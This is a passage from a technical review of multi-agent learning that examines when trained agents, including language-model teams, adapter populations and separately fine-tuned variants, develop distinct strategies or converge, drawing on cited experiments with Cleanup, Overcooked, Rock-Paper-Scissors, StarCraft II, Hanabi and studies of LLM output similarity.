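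Emmons and colleagues tested how common such instability is by generating games with two to five players and two to five actions, and searching for the best symmetric strategy in each. In games with random payoffs, the best strategy they found was a mixture of actions 36 to 60 per cent of the time. In games that paid most when everyone chose the same action, it was always a fixed action, so players had no reason to adopt different strategies.

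Searches with a standard local optimisation method and with the replicator equation had almost the same success rates, but both considered only teams of identical agents. The similar rates therefore don't show that evolution and gradient training would produce the same splits.

### Shared weights, labels and observations

If both agents in the two-action game run the same network on the same input, p and q are always equal, so the team can't earn more than 1/2 on average. Further training won't make the agents' policies differ.

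Amir and colleagues measured a gain of 1 in the version of this game they tested (see the table). The highest possible reward is 1, so the teams with a shared network must have earned nothing. A shared network that tossed a fair coin for each agent would earn 1/2, reducing the gain to 1/2. The definition of R_hom excludes such a network because it requires identical actions as well as identical policies. The measured gain of 1 suggests that the test used each policy's most likely action instead of sampling from its probabilities.

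A label that identifies the agent removes the barrier, but how quickly the agents separate depends on how strongly the label affects the network's output. Suppose that the network chooses the first action with probability 1/2 + a + εb for agent 1 and 1/2 + a − εb for agent 2. Here a and b are trainable weights, and ε is the strength of the label's influence. The reward is

1/2 − 2a² + 2ε²b².

Training drives a to zero and increases b, so the agents separate. The gap between them grows at 4ε² times its size, so a label with a tenth of the influence makes the split a hundred times slower. A large network may barely respond to a label at first, so training may end before its agents have separated.

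Differences in what agents observe can have a similar effect. Amir and colleagues gave agents with a shared network a sensor that detected nearby teammates in the task with two goals. As they increased its range from 0 to 0.35, the advantage of separate networks shrank, because agents that sensed each other could head for different goals. They ran this test only four times, but the result is consistent with earlier findings.

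Agents with labels can always keep the same roles, but an agent that has only its observations takes whichever role suits its current position, so two agents that swap places also swap roles. Such a team divides its work without containing two lasting strategies, because every member would respond to the same situation in the same way.

### Cleaners and eaters

Language models are a harder test because all the agents start with the same network and the same behavior. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained teams of language models to play simple video games. Each agent had its own adapter on a shared frozen base model, which was Qwen3-4B in most experiments.

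In Cleanup, seven agents with no assigned roles share a river and an orchard. Dirt builds up in the river, and apples grow only while the river is clean enough. The team's reward is the number of apples its members eat, so cleaning earns nothing directly.

At each training step, the team played several episodes, and every agent's adapter learned from how far the team's score in each episode was above or below the team's average. This method fails if the team always scores zero, because no episode is then better or worse than the average. With basic commands such as turning and stepping, the untrained model chose its cleaning beam 96 per cent of the time, even when it faced away from the dirt. Training on these commands raised the figure to 98 per cent, and the team never ate an apple.

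Mao and Perrault therefore gave the agents a menu of short tasks, such as "clean the dirt at this position" or "eat that apple". A program removed tasks that couldn't succeed and carried out the one the model chose. With the menu and separate adapters, the team ate 93 apples per episode.

The team divided its work. Three agents ate apples in the orchard, three stayed by the river and ate none, and one hardly moved. Mao and Perrault report about 57 to 60 apples for each of the three eaters. Those counts add up to at least 171, so they can't be averages from the evaluation in which the whole team ate 93.

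The researchers also removed parts of the method to find out what the division depended on. The results cover two more games. In Overcooked, two cooks prepare and deliver soup. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples from patches that die if all their apples are picked.

| Agents | Cleanup: apples | Overcooked: soups | Commons Harvest: apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with menu | 0 | 0.2 | 77 |
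| Separate adapters, basic commands | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate adapters, free-form commands | 60 | 0 | 92 |
| One shared adapter, with menu | 0.1 | 2.3 | 90 |
| Separate adapters, with menu | 93 | 6.8 | 96 |

The shared adapter almost completely failed at Cleanup. The team briefly reached about 55 apples in some training rounds, then fell back, and its members all behaved alike. The prompts that Mao and Perrault print include each agent's number, which the shared adapter could have used to tell the agents apart. The shared adapter did almost as well as separate adapters in Commons Harvest, where agents don't need different roles.

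Separate adapters alone also failed to produce lasting, distinct strategies. When the agents wrote free-form commands, naming an action and its target, instead of choosing from a menu, all seven ate apples, and the one that ate the most changed from episode to episode. Mao and Perrault argue that a short menu lets each adapter develop a stable preference among a few options, while free-form commands spread its learning over too many possible outputs.

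Cleanup has features that the curvature results associate with a gain from specialization. The team earns nothing unless somebody cleans the river and somebody eats the apples, much as a team under a worst-task reward earns nothing if any task is neglected. One agent could alternate between the two jobs, but it would lose time walking between the river and the orchard. This probably makes specialists more productive, although Amir and colleagues' theory doesn't account for time spent moving.

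The evidence for roles in Cleanup is limited. With the menu and separate adapters, the team ate an average of about 93 apples over five training runs, so the reward is repeatable. But Mao and Perrault checked who did what in only one run, and each comparison in the table also comes from a single run. They did not disturb the roles to see whether further training would restore them.

### A worker and an idler

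In the Overcooked layout in the table, each cook works in a separate half of the kitchen that contains everything needed to make soup. The trained pair delivered 6.8 soups per episode without dividing the work or passing each other anything. One cook did most of the loading and covered every later stage, while the other waited in 72 per cent of its choices.

Mao and Perrault then placed each cook in the kitchen alone. One delivered four soups and the other delivered two, so both had learned the whole job. They behaved differently when together, but they had not developed complementary skills. Nothing in the task requires one cook to wait, and it isn't clear whether training would restore this difference after a disturbance.

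They compared this with a second layout, in which one half of the kitchen has the ingredients and the other has the pots and the serving window. The trained pair delivered 7.6 soups per episode together and none when either cook worked alone. The untrained model delivered none, which shows that the pair had learned to pass ingredients across the counter. The result for cooks working alone adds little, because no cook can finish a soup alone in this layout. The layout also determines which cook does which job, so this is not a case of identical agents choosing different roles.

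### Roles assigned beforehand

Many language-model teams start with roles that a developer has written. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of agents on tasks that included finding routes across a grid. One agent wrote and ran code to calculate a route, and the other checked the result and gave the final list of moves. Both started from the small language model Qwen3-1.7B.

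| Team | Routes solved |
|---|---|
| One untrained agent | 5.0% |
| Two agents trained alone, then combined | 16.0% |
| Two agents trained together | 96.0% |
| The same two agents with their roles swapped | 6.0% |

The fall from 96.0 to 6.0 per cent shows that the two policies had become very different and could not replace each other, but not that identical agents divided the work themselves. Each agent's prompt described its role, and its reward combined the team's result with a score for its own part of the job. During training, each network received only the prompts for its own role, so poor performance in the other role is unsurprising, whether or not the team's reward favoured specialists.

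The task also did not require separate networks. In another comparison by Zhao and colleagues, a single network learned both roles, with the role prompts acting as labels, and solved 96.0 per cent of the routes, compared with 97.0 per cent for separate networks.

The benefit of separate networks varied with how much the roles had in common. On three coding benchmarks, where one agent wrote programs and the other wrote tests for them, separate networks scored about 2.4 percentage points higher on average than a shared one. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, the shared network scored 39.6 per cent and the separate ones 35.2 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent that used tools in mathematics often had to reason as well, so it benefited from the training data of the agent that only reasoned.

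The searcher and generator in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* also had assigned roles, and their rewards differed even more. The searcher was rewarded for finding sufficient evidence that the generator would use. The generator was rewarded for answering correctly, or for declining to answer when the evidence was insufficient. Such different rewards give two agents an incentive to diverge even if a team with one common reward would gain nothing from specialists.

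## Matchmaking, copying and replacement

Training programs contain rules outside the gradient update. A matchmaking rule determines each agent's opponents, and a replacement rule determines which policies are removed from the population and which ones replace them. These rules can split a population into distinct strategies when payoffs alone would not, or remove a split that payoffs would have maintained.

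### Games without a best strategy

In non-transitive games, every strategy loses to some other strategy. Rock-Paper-Scissors is the smallest example, and the video game StarCraft II is a much larger one. Self-play in these games tends to cycle. A policy that mostly plays Rock learns Paper by playing against a copy of itself, then Scissors, then Rock again. *DiffFP* (2025), a paper on self-play for continuous control, lists such cycles among the reasons self-play often fails to settle. A population that cycles this way has not split into distinct strategies, because it has only one at a time.

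Copying in proportion to payoff doesn't settle either. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues explain that in zero-sum games under the replicator equation, dominated strategies die out and the population then cycles among the rest. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the product of the three shares stays constant. A population that starts with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent has a product of 0.030, so it never reaches the even mixture, where the product is 0.037. In discrete generations it moves further away. Only the long-run average of the shares approaches the even mixture.

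### One-way matches

Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *Pick Your Battles*, tested whether the choice of opponents can keep several strategies in use. They first identify a class of games in which it makes little difference. Suppose that each policy v has a single skill level, f(v), and that results depend only on the difference in skill:

φ(v, w) = σ(f(v) − f(w)),

where φ is v's result against w and σ is an increasing function. Chess ratings rest on this assumption. Whoever the opponent is, the gradient for v is then a positive number times the gradient of f. Every opponent moves v in the same direction, only at a different speed, so matchmaking can't give two agents different goals.

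In a non-transitive game, different opponents push an agent in different directions. Practice against Rock moves it towards Paper, and practice against Paper moves it towards Scissors. An agent that meets all three equally often gets no net push because the gradients cancel.

In a population of three agents, A learns only from its matches against B, B only from C, and C only from A. If A plays Paper, B plays Rock and C plays Scissors, each agent beats the opponent it learns from, and none can improve. If A's policy shifts slightly towards Rock, its matches against B push it back to Paper, so this split passes the return test.

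The same three policies are unstable if each agent learns from both others. The Rock player then meets one Paper and one Scissors and earns 0 on average, but would earn 1/2 by switching to Scissors. The other two players would also gain by switching to the action they currently beat. The game is the same in both cases, so the matchmaking rule maintains the split.

### Specialists that keep changing places

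Garnelo and colleagues compared nine matchmaking rules, which they call interaction graphs. Most of their experiments used populations of four policy-gradient agents. One game was a continuous version of Rock-Paper-Scissors, where each action is a point on a plane and a strong Rock beats a weak one.

When every agent learned from every other, they all had the same objective and tended to converge on one strategy. Agents arranged in a one-way ring, where each learned only from the next, developed more varied strategies. Rules that let an agent learn only from opponents it was already beating also encouraged specialisation, although Garnelo and colleagues warn that such agents may become easier to exploit.

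Specialised populations could still cycle. In a ring of four, the agents kept changing strategy slowly, one at a time, while the population continued to cover all three strategies. This may be because three strategies can't fill a ring of four so that every agent beats the opponent it learns against. If D plays Rock, then C should play Paper, B Scissors and A Rock. But D learns from its matches against A, so D should switch to Paper, which gives C a reason to switch to Scissors, and the changes continue around the ring.

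A ring of three with a fourth agent that learns from everyone avoids this problem. It worked well in the continuous game, though it sometimes cycled too. With seven strategies instead of three, more of the populations cycled. When a population cycles, all the strategies remain present but no agent keeps the same one, so checking only that every strategy is present would miss the turnover.

Garnelo and colleagues compared diversity and performance using only the ten most diverse of fifteen populations under each rule. Their results may therefore overstate what a rule usually achieves.

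The rules ranked differently in StarCraft II. Garnelo and colleagues trained four agents under each rule, all playing the same one of the game's three factions, and tested them against opponents that followed fixed strategies.

| Each agent learns from | Best agent's win rate | Unit types built | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 47% | 89% | 39% |
| The next agent in a ring of three; a fourth learns from all | 46% | 74% | 29% |
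| The next agent in a ring of four | 30% | 74% | 12% |
| Opponents it beats, if it belongs to the equilibrium mixture; otherwise itself | 43% | 63% | 3% |
| Past versions of itself | 44% | 53% | 0% |

The diversity score is the squared difference in production between the two most similar agents, measured on the unit type where they differ most. A population with three distinct agents and one duplicate would score zero. Learning from everyone produced the most variety here, although it had led to collapse in the simpler game. The rule based on the equilibrium mixture failed because the mixture shrank to a single agent. A matchmaking rule that maintains a split in a small game may therefore not do so in a large one. However, the figures have no error bars, and building different units is only a rough sign of a different strategy.

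### Stored opponents

A trainer can also stop the cycling by keeping old policies and training new ones against them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the simplest version, fictitious self-play, as training each new policy against opponents drawn with equal probability from all earlier policies.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method from 2017, choose the mixture more carefully. *COvolve* (2026), which applies the method to policies and environments written by language models, describes the steps:

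1. Play every stored policy of one player against every stored policy of the other, and record the average payoffs in a matrix.
2. Calculate from the matrix how one player should mix its stored policies.
3. Train a new policy for the other player to do as well as possible against that mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the store, and repeat.

Suppose both players in Rock-Paper-Scissors start with only Rock. The best reply is Paper, which is added first. The equilibrium of the game with Rock and Paper is to play Paper every time, so Scissors is added next. With all three in the store, the equilibrium is to play each one-third of the time, and the procedure stops because no new policy can gain. Fictitious self-play takes longer because, after Rock and Paper, the next policy faces an equal mixture of the two, and the best reply to that mixture is Paper again.

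The second round of this example also shows a weakness of PSRO, because the equilibrium gave Rock no weight. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), in which a language model writes each new policy as a program, suggests that the mixture often concentrates on the newest counter-policy. A new program may then beat that policy but do badly against the other stored policies.

League training builds on stored opponents and also gives agents different jobs. DeepMind used it in 2019 to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program. *Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes the jobs by their opponents:

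- **Main agents** train against themselves and against past versions of every agent in the league.
- **League exploiters** train against all the past agents, which rewards them for finding weaknesses in the league as a whole.
- **Main exploiters** train to beat the main agents.

At each step, the program draws an opponent for each learner based on the learner's role, plays the match and updates the learner. The league grows as the program saves copies of the learners. The program selects past opponents by prioritised fictitious self-play, which Garnelo and colleagues describe as choosing opponents more often the better they perform against the agent in training.

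This variety probably would not last without the special matchmaking. Stored policies stay different only because they are no longer trained. The exploiters keep learning, but they are assigned different objectives from the main agents, much as language models in a team are assigned different roles.

A direct test would take a trained league, let all its members learn from one another on equal terms, and check whether their strategies stayed distinct. Garnelo and colleagues provide only indirect evidence, because they compared separate populations under different rules instead of removing a rule partway through. The calculation for three agents suggests that a Rock, a Paper and a Scissors policy taken from a PSRO store would start to change as soon as they trained against one another. With a plain policy gradient, this could go unnoticed for a long time, since the method barely changes near-pure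 policies.

### Copying leads to a common ancestor

Population-based training copies good policies over bad ones, so it discards strategies. Copying removes variety even when all members are equally good. Suppose that in each round, the program overwrites one randomly chosen member with a copy of another randomly chosen member. After enough rounds, all members descend from the same original member.

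To find out how long this takes, follow the ancestry of the current members backwards. Suppose that k separate lineages remain. A replacement merges two of them if both the new copy and its parent belong to those k, which has a probability of

k(k − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

The average wait for each merger is one divided by this probability. Adding up the waits from k = n down to k = 2 gives

(n − 1)²

replacements. With n = 4, the first merger takes 1 replacement, the second takes 2 on average and the last takes 6, for a total of 9. With n = 8 the total is 49.

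*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) applies population-based training to two groups of four language-model adapters. The program replaces one adapter in each group every 10 steps, making 20 replacements per group over the 200 steps of training. If copying were neutral, meaning that the program chose at random which adapter to copy and which to replace, all four adapters in a group would descend from a single original within 20 replacements about 95 per cent of the time.

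Members with a common ancestor can still differ, because each copy continues to learn. But they can differ only in what has changed since that ancestor, and any split among the original members is gone. Nine rounds are 90 training steps, so a new split would have to develop in roughly that time.

PopuLoRA discards the lowest-rated adapter and takes parents from the top of the ranking, which usually makes lineages disappear faster than copying without regard to rating would. If one adapter supplied every copy and its copies always outranked the other originals, its descendants would fill the group in three rounds.

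Crossover, in which a child combines the weights of two parents, changes the calculation more fundamentally. Four of PopuLoRA's eight copying operations are crossovers. One takes each layer's weights from one parent or the other, so different layers may trace back to different original adapters. Another averages the parents, so the child has no single ancestor even within a layer. The figure of nine rounds is therefore a reference point for single-parent copying, and the actual ancestry of PopuLoRA's adapters may be quite different.

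### Teachers and students

In PopuLoRA, four teachers write short programming problems and four students try to solve them. All eight are adapters on one frozen model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A student earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for an answer in the wrong format.

A teacher's reward is -1 for an invalid problem. For a valid problem, it is the fraction of the student's attempts that fail, or 0 if they all fail. The student makes eight attempts, so the teacher gets the highest reward, 7/8, when the student solves the problem exactly once. After each match, the program updates both adapters' skill ratings, and it tends to pair evenly matched teachers and students.

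New adapters are at a disadvantage under this system. In a separate test, children took 10 to 20 steps to regain their parents' performance, but the next replacement round comes after 10 steps. The program also ranks adapters by a cautious estimate of their skill, which lowers the rank of those with uncertain ratings. A variant that needs time to become good at something different could be replaced before it does.

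Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared the population with a single adapter that both wrote and solved problems. Within 100 steps, that adapter was writing problems as trivial as multiplying a number by 3. In the population, the problems became more complex, and teachers and students took turns having the advantage.

The table shows average scores on programming and mathematics benchmarks. The largest population had completed only half of its training.

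| Adapters | LiveCodeBench | All programming | All mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, in both roles | 16.5 | 54.5 | 37.1 | 42.3 |
| One teacher | 16.6 | 56.4 | 39.9 | 44.9 |
| One student | 17.3 | 57.1 | 40.4 | 45.4 |
| Four teachers | 27.1 | 58.8 | 39.0 | 44.9 |
| Four students | 27.4 | 58.9 | 39.8 | 45.5 |
| Eight teachers | 21.1 | 56.8 | 36.5 | 42.6 |
| Eight students | 20.9 | 56.8 | 36.4 | 42.5 |

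One teacher and one student did as well overall as four of each. The larger group's clear advantage was on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems. Creus Castanyer and colleagues write that the population beat the single adapter on every mathematics benchmark, but in their detailed results it scored lower on two of the seven, with 5.8 per cent against 8.3 on problems from the 2024 AIME competition and about 84.4 against 85.6 on GSM8K. They conclude that separating the two roles matters most, and the results support this. But that separation was built in, because teachers and students have different rewards from the start, so it doesn't show that the four teachers, or the four students, developed different strategies.

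### Different strength or different strategies

The main evidence for specialisation within each group is that the skill ratings started out equal and then diverged. Creus Castanyer and colleagues take this to show "genuine specialisation rather than homogeneous copies". However, their appendix describes the adapters as generally strong reasoners instead of narrow specialists, and the benchmark scores fit that description better. On LiveCodeBench, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.1 points among the students and 0.3 among the teachers.

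A skill rating reduces all of an adapter's matches to one estimate of strength. Chess players who use the same openings and plans will have different ratings if some calculate better than others. Conversely, three players who always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively will have the same rating if they meet one another equally often, even though their strategies differ. A spread in ratings is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a split into distinct strategies.

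Creus Castanyer and colleagues also show that each student's success rate varied from teacher to teacher, and interpret this as specialisation. But a teacher who sets harder problems lowers every student's success rate. If one student solves 80 per cent of the first teacher's problems and 40 per cent of the second's, and another solves 60 and 20 per cent, the first student is 20 points better with both teachers, whereas specialisation would mean that the students' ranking depends on the teacher.

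The experiments also do not isolate the effect of copying. They vary the number of adapters but include no population of four teachers and four students with replacement switched off, so it is unclear whether the adapters stayed similar because of copying or because their rewards did not favor differences between them.

### Takeover and renewed variety in Habitats

In *PopuLoRA*, all the teachers compete for the same four places under one ranking. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) instead gives each policy its own objective. Each member of the population pairs a reward function with the policy trained on it. In every generation, the program scores every policy on every reward function. A pair survives only if its policy beats every other policy on the pair's reward function and also does better than random play.

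Surviving policies receive no further training. A language model called the Planner proposes new objectives based on the scores, a second model writes them as code, and new policies learn them from scratch.

Policies have a limited training budget, so one trained on a different objective may turn out to be better at a specialist's own task. The specialist then disappears together with its objective. Bolouri and colleagues describe how this affected three runs of a card game with no fixed goal, in which a policy moves cards between a deck, a hand and three places on a table:

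- **Takeover and renewed variety.** In the first run, a policy trained on multiplication and evenly spaced sequences also outperformed the specialists in four simpler objectives, such as placing cards in ascending order. The population shrank to a few broadly successful behaviours. Later generations added new objectives involving prime numbers, divisibility, and odd and even cards, and variety increased again.
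- **A later turnover.** The second run first built up a collection of specialists. Then several policies displaced established ones, among them the specialist in collecting three equal cards. New objectives again followed.
- **Stable diversification.** The third run kept a broad mixture of objectives throughout. Individual specialists still lost their places, but no policy displaced many of them at once.

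These histories show that a rule meant to reward specialists can still allow a generalist to take over. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, since there are only three and Bolouri and colleagues give no figures for how far variety fell.

The recovery in the first run doesn't satisfy the return test, because the Planner commissioned different specialists and the displaced ones did not come back. The Planner is instructed to explore when performance is high and diversity is low, so the renewed variety came at least partly from a designed pressure.

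Bolouri and colleagues compared the full system with a version that lacks the Planner. Their diversity score measures how differently policies perform across the population's reward functions. In the card game's final generation, it averaged 0.67 with the Planner and 0.39 without it, with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.27 over three runs. As they acknowledge, each system is scored on reward functions it generated itself, so the two numbers aren't on the same scale.

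Variety in this system also depends heavily on which language model supplies the new objectives. In runs of 30 generations, Gemini 4 Argon's final score was 0.80, 62 per cent higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 110 per cent higher than that of the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash.

For a fairer comparison, Bolouri and colleagues took 15 frozen policies from each system and trained a controller to choose among them on ten new card tasks. After 10,000 practice games, the controller using the full system's policies outperformed a policy trained from scratch in 62 per cent of the tasks, counting ties as half, compared with 53 per cent for the system without the Planner. After 5,000 games the two were almost level, at 47 and 48 per cent. The extra variety may therefore be useful, but the advantage is modest.

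### Protecting niches

The main remedy for takeover is to limit which policies compete with each other. Quality-diversity search does this by looking for many good solutions that behave differently. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) contrasts it with self-play, which looks for the most robust solution instead of all the ways to beat an opponent.

The best-known method is MAP-Elites. A designer chooses a few measurable features of behaviour, such as a robot's speed and how often its feet touch the ground, and divides their values into cells. The program keeps the best policy found so far in each cell. It repeatedly picks a stored policy, makes a changed copy, and measures the copy's behaviour to find its cell. The copy enters if the cell is empty or it scores higher than the policy already there.

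Suppose four policies in different cells score 9, 8, 5 and 4, and a newcomer scoring 8.5 behaves like the one scoring 8. A rule that discards the lowest score would remove the policy scoring 4, and its behaviour would disappear. MAP-Elites would replace the policy scoring 8 instead, so all four behaviours would remain.

Behaviour defines the cells, so a policy can occupy only one, however good it is, and cannot displace policies in the others. In Habitats, by contrast, objectives define the niches, so one policy that is good at several objectives can displace several specialists. The fixed species sizes that Leibo and colleagues use offer similar protection against this displacement.

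MAP-Elites can also be combined with competition. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* describes Digital Red Queen, a system in which a language model evolves small programs that fight for survival in a simulated computer's memory. Each generation competes against the previous winners, and MAP-Elites preserves variety within each generation.

This kind of protection doesn't require rare strategies to score higher than common ones. If the designer removes the cells and ranks all the policies together, the high scorers can take over, and chance in copying will gradually eliminate lineages even when policies score equally. The choice of features also determines which differences are protected. Two strategies in the same cell still compete for one place, while a difference that has no effect on payoffs can give a policy its own cell.

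A well-filled archive may also lack distinct groups. The search is designed to fill every cell, including those between two very different behaviours, so the archive can end up evenly spread with no gap, like the Hawk-Dove population.

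## Variants trained separately from a common base

Variants that train separately from one base model have no matchmaking, copying or shared payoff to link them. In the terms of the influencer's game, Δ, the effect of another agent's displacement, is zero. The gap between two variants near the same optimum therefore changes at the rate A, the effect of a variant's own displacement. Three things can happen to a difference between them:

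- If both variants are near the same peak of reward, A is negative. Each returns to the peak, and the gap closes.
- If reward is flat between them, A is zero. The gap persists because nothing removes it, although noise in training can widen or narrow it.
- If they are near different peaks, each returns to its own peak after a small disturbance, and the difference persists.

Variants trained separately each pass the return test on their own, but nothing maintains the mix. Suppose a company trains 50 versions of one model, and 30 settle at one peak and 20 at another. If the company deletes the 20, the other 30 stay where they are. In Hawk-Dove, by contrast, removing the Doves would make Dove the better action for the remaining Hawks.

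The policy a variant learns depends on its data, its objective, the order of its training and its random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

### Different seeds, different functions

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained image classifiers on the same photographs from different random starting weights. The finished networks had similar accuracy but made different mistakes. Snapshots from a single run made mostly the same predictions, even when their weights had moved far apart. Predictions differed much more between networks from different runs, whose weights were almost unrelated.

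Accuracy limits how much two networks can disagree. If each classifies 90 per cent of images correctly, they can disagree on at most 20 per cent. Fort and colleagues therefore divided the disagreement by the error rate before comparing networks of different accuracy.

These networks computed different functions but did not form groups, because any two finished networks were about as dissimilar as any other two. The ten networks, each trained with a different seed, therefore fail the separation test unless we count each one as its own group.

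The networks also had no common base. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes a later finding that runs which share their training up to an early point, and then see the examples in different orders, end up in the same "basin", a region of weights with low error. A straight line between their weights crosses no region of high error. Variants fine-tuned from one base model share far more than the beginning of their training, so experiments with random starting weights probably overstate how much a change of seed would separate such variants.

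### Conventions that clash

Seeds can matter more when an agent has to coordinate with a partner. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten identical levers and earn 1 if they choose the same one. A policy trained by self-play settles on one lever and always earns 1 when paired with a copy of itself. Two policies from separate runs have only a one in ten chance of settling on the same lever.

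Each policy's choice passes the return test. If a policy that favours lever 3 starts choosing other levers occasionally, its copy still mostly chooses lever 3, so training moves the policy back towards lever 3. But no run's reward depends on which lever the other runs settled on.

These policies stay different because they are trained separately, and joint training would probably erase the difference. If 60 per cent of a population chose lever 3 and 40 per cent chose lever 7, and partners met at random, the first group would average a reward of 0.6 and the second 0.4. The more common choice receives more reward, as in Stag Hunt.

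Hu and colleagues found the same problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints about colour or rank. In one pair of trained agents, the first hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but the second took it to mean "play your second card".

The researchers trained twelve agents with each method, using four network designs and three seeds per design. They compared self-play scores with cross-play scores, which agents earn when paired with agents from other runs.

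| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play shuffles the colour names differently for each player during training, which makes it harder for players to attach a private meaning to one colour. The extra task is to predict whether a card is playable.

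Seeds alone do not explain the drop to 2.52, because many of the pairs also had different network designs. An earlier self-play agent scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in seed, although Hu and colleagues had selected that agent for its good cross-play. However, *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) reports 30 runs in a much smaller version of Hanabi where different random starts were enough to produce conventions that failed when agents from different runs played together.

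Later methods make separately trained agents more compatible. In three-player Hanabi, agents trained with other-play scored 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 in cross-play, according to *Off-Belief Learning* (2021). The paper's own method left a significantly smaller gap between the two scores. *The Convention Gap* (2026) explains that this method trains a policy to interpret its partner's past actions as if a fixed policy had taken them, so the actions cannot acquire private meanings.

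Another approach is to reward randomness more strongly, which also works against specialising in Hawk-Dove. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) tried this in three games. In a card game, a gap between self-play and cross-play scores remained at every reward strength tested. In level-based foraging, the two scores were close, but self-play was still higher. In a version of Overcooked, cross-play scores matched self-play scores only after the added randomness had badly reduced the latter.

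### Similar answers from different language models

Separate training can also produce very similar behaviour. Interpreting the evidence from language models requires distinguishing between variety within one model (how much its answers to the same question vary) and variety between models. A model that repeats itself may still differ from every other model, and fifty models that each give varied answers may all share the same range of answers.

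Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended questions and focused on 25 models. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated a similarity score for pairs of answers, with 1 for the closest match.

The average similarity between answers from the same model exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between answers from two different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so some pairs of models gave answers about as alike as those from a single model. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

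Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated questions, about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and some vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, roughly the lower end of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models.

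Some excess similarity remained, since 61.2 per cent of the pairs in the original study scored above 0.8, compared with between 20 and 32 per cent of the different-idea pairs. But the 61.2 per cent comes from answers by the same model, so the excess is evidence of repetition within models and little evidence of similarity between them.

The two papers also disagree about metaphors for time. The version of *Artificial Hivemind* that Schaeffer and colleagues quote reports that the answers formed "just two primary clusters", one about rivers and one about weavers. Another version more cautiously describes two visible regions in a two-dimensional plot. Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 90.2 per cent of answers from 43 of the original models, and weaving in only 3.3 per cent. In their own sample from 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent of answers contained a river, and many other comparisons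 appeared less often.

Like the share of Hawk actions, these totals do not show which models give the rarer answers. Every model might mention a river four times in five, or a few models might account for most of the exceptions. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test this for each model, but they noticed that answers offering several metaphors came mostly from 5 of the 15 models. This could be a real but small difference in strategy between models.

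When the prompt told each model that it was a poet who avoids clichés, one measure of variety rose by 66 per cent within models and by 26 per cent between them. On another measure, variety between models did not rise, and the number of distinct ideas did not increase significantly.

### Shared mistakes

Mistakes are a useful test of similarity because accurate models must agree on most correct answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered incorrectly.

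| Dataset | Models | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Common ancestry explains only part of the agreement. In the Hugging Face data, a shared developer added about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate and a shared architecture added about 8. Models that shared neither still agreed about 40 per cent of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these factors.

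Chance is a weak comparison here too, because some wrong options would tempt almost anyone. For creative tasks, Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that language models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did.

The similarity has practical effects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. The models still differed in which questions they got wrong, since at least one was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

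### How reinforcement learning narrows a model

Reinforcement learning can reduce variety within a model. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, who found that code written by a language model varied less than the code in its training data. The loss of variety was greater in models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. In an extreme case, Barzdukas and colleagues rewarded one of two personas, and the other practically disappeared.

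As training narrows the range of answers each model gives, the differences between models can grow or shrink. In the earlier example, a softmax policy has two equally good answers and a third that earns nothing. If one variant starts with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 for the good answers, and another starts with 0.3 and 0.5, each increasingly favours the answer it initially preferred. Each variant's answers become less varied, while the difference between the two variants grows.

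Variants of one base model start out favoring the same answers. If they train for the same reward, they tend to narrow to the same answer, unless noise early in training reverses the ranking of two answers they favored almost equally. Training them for different rewards can lead to different answers.

### Two million models and their parents

Variants can also become parents of further variants. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps these lineages on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The study builds family trees from records of 1.86 million models, using tags that identify a model's parent.

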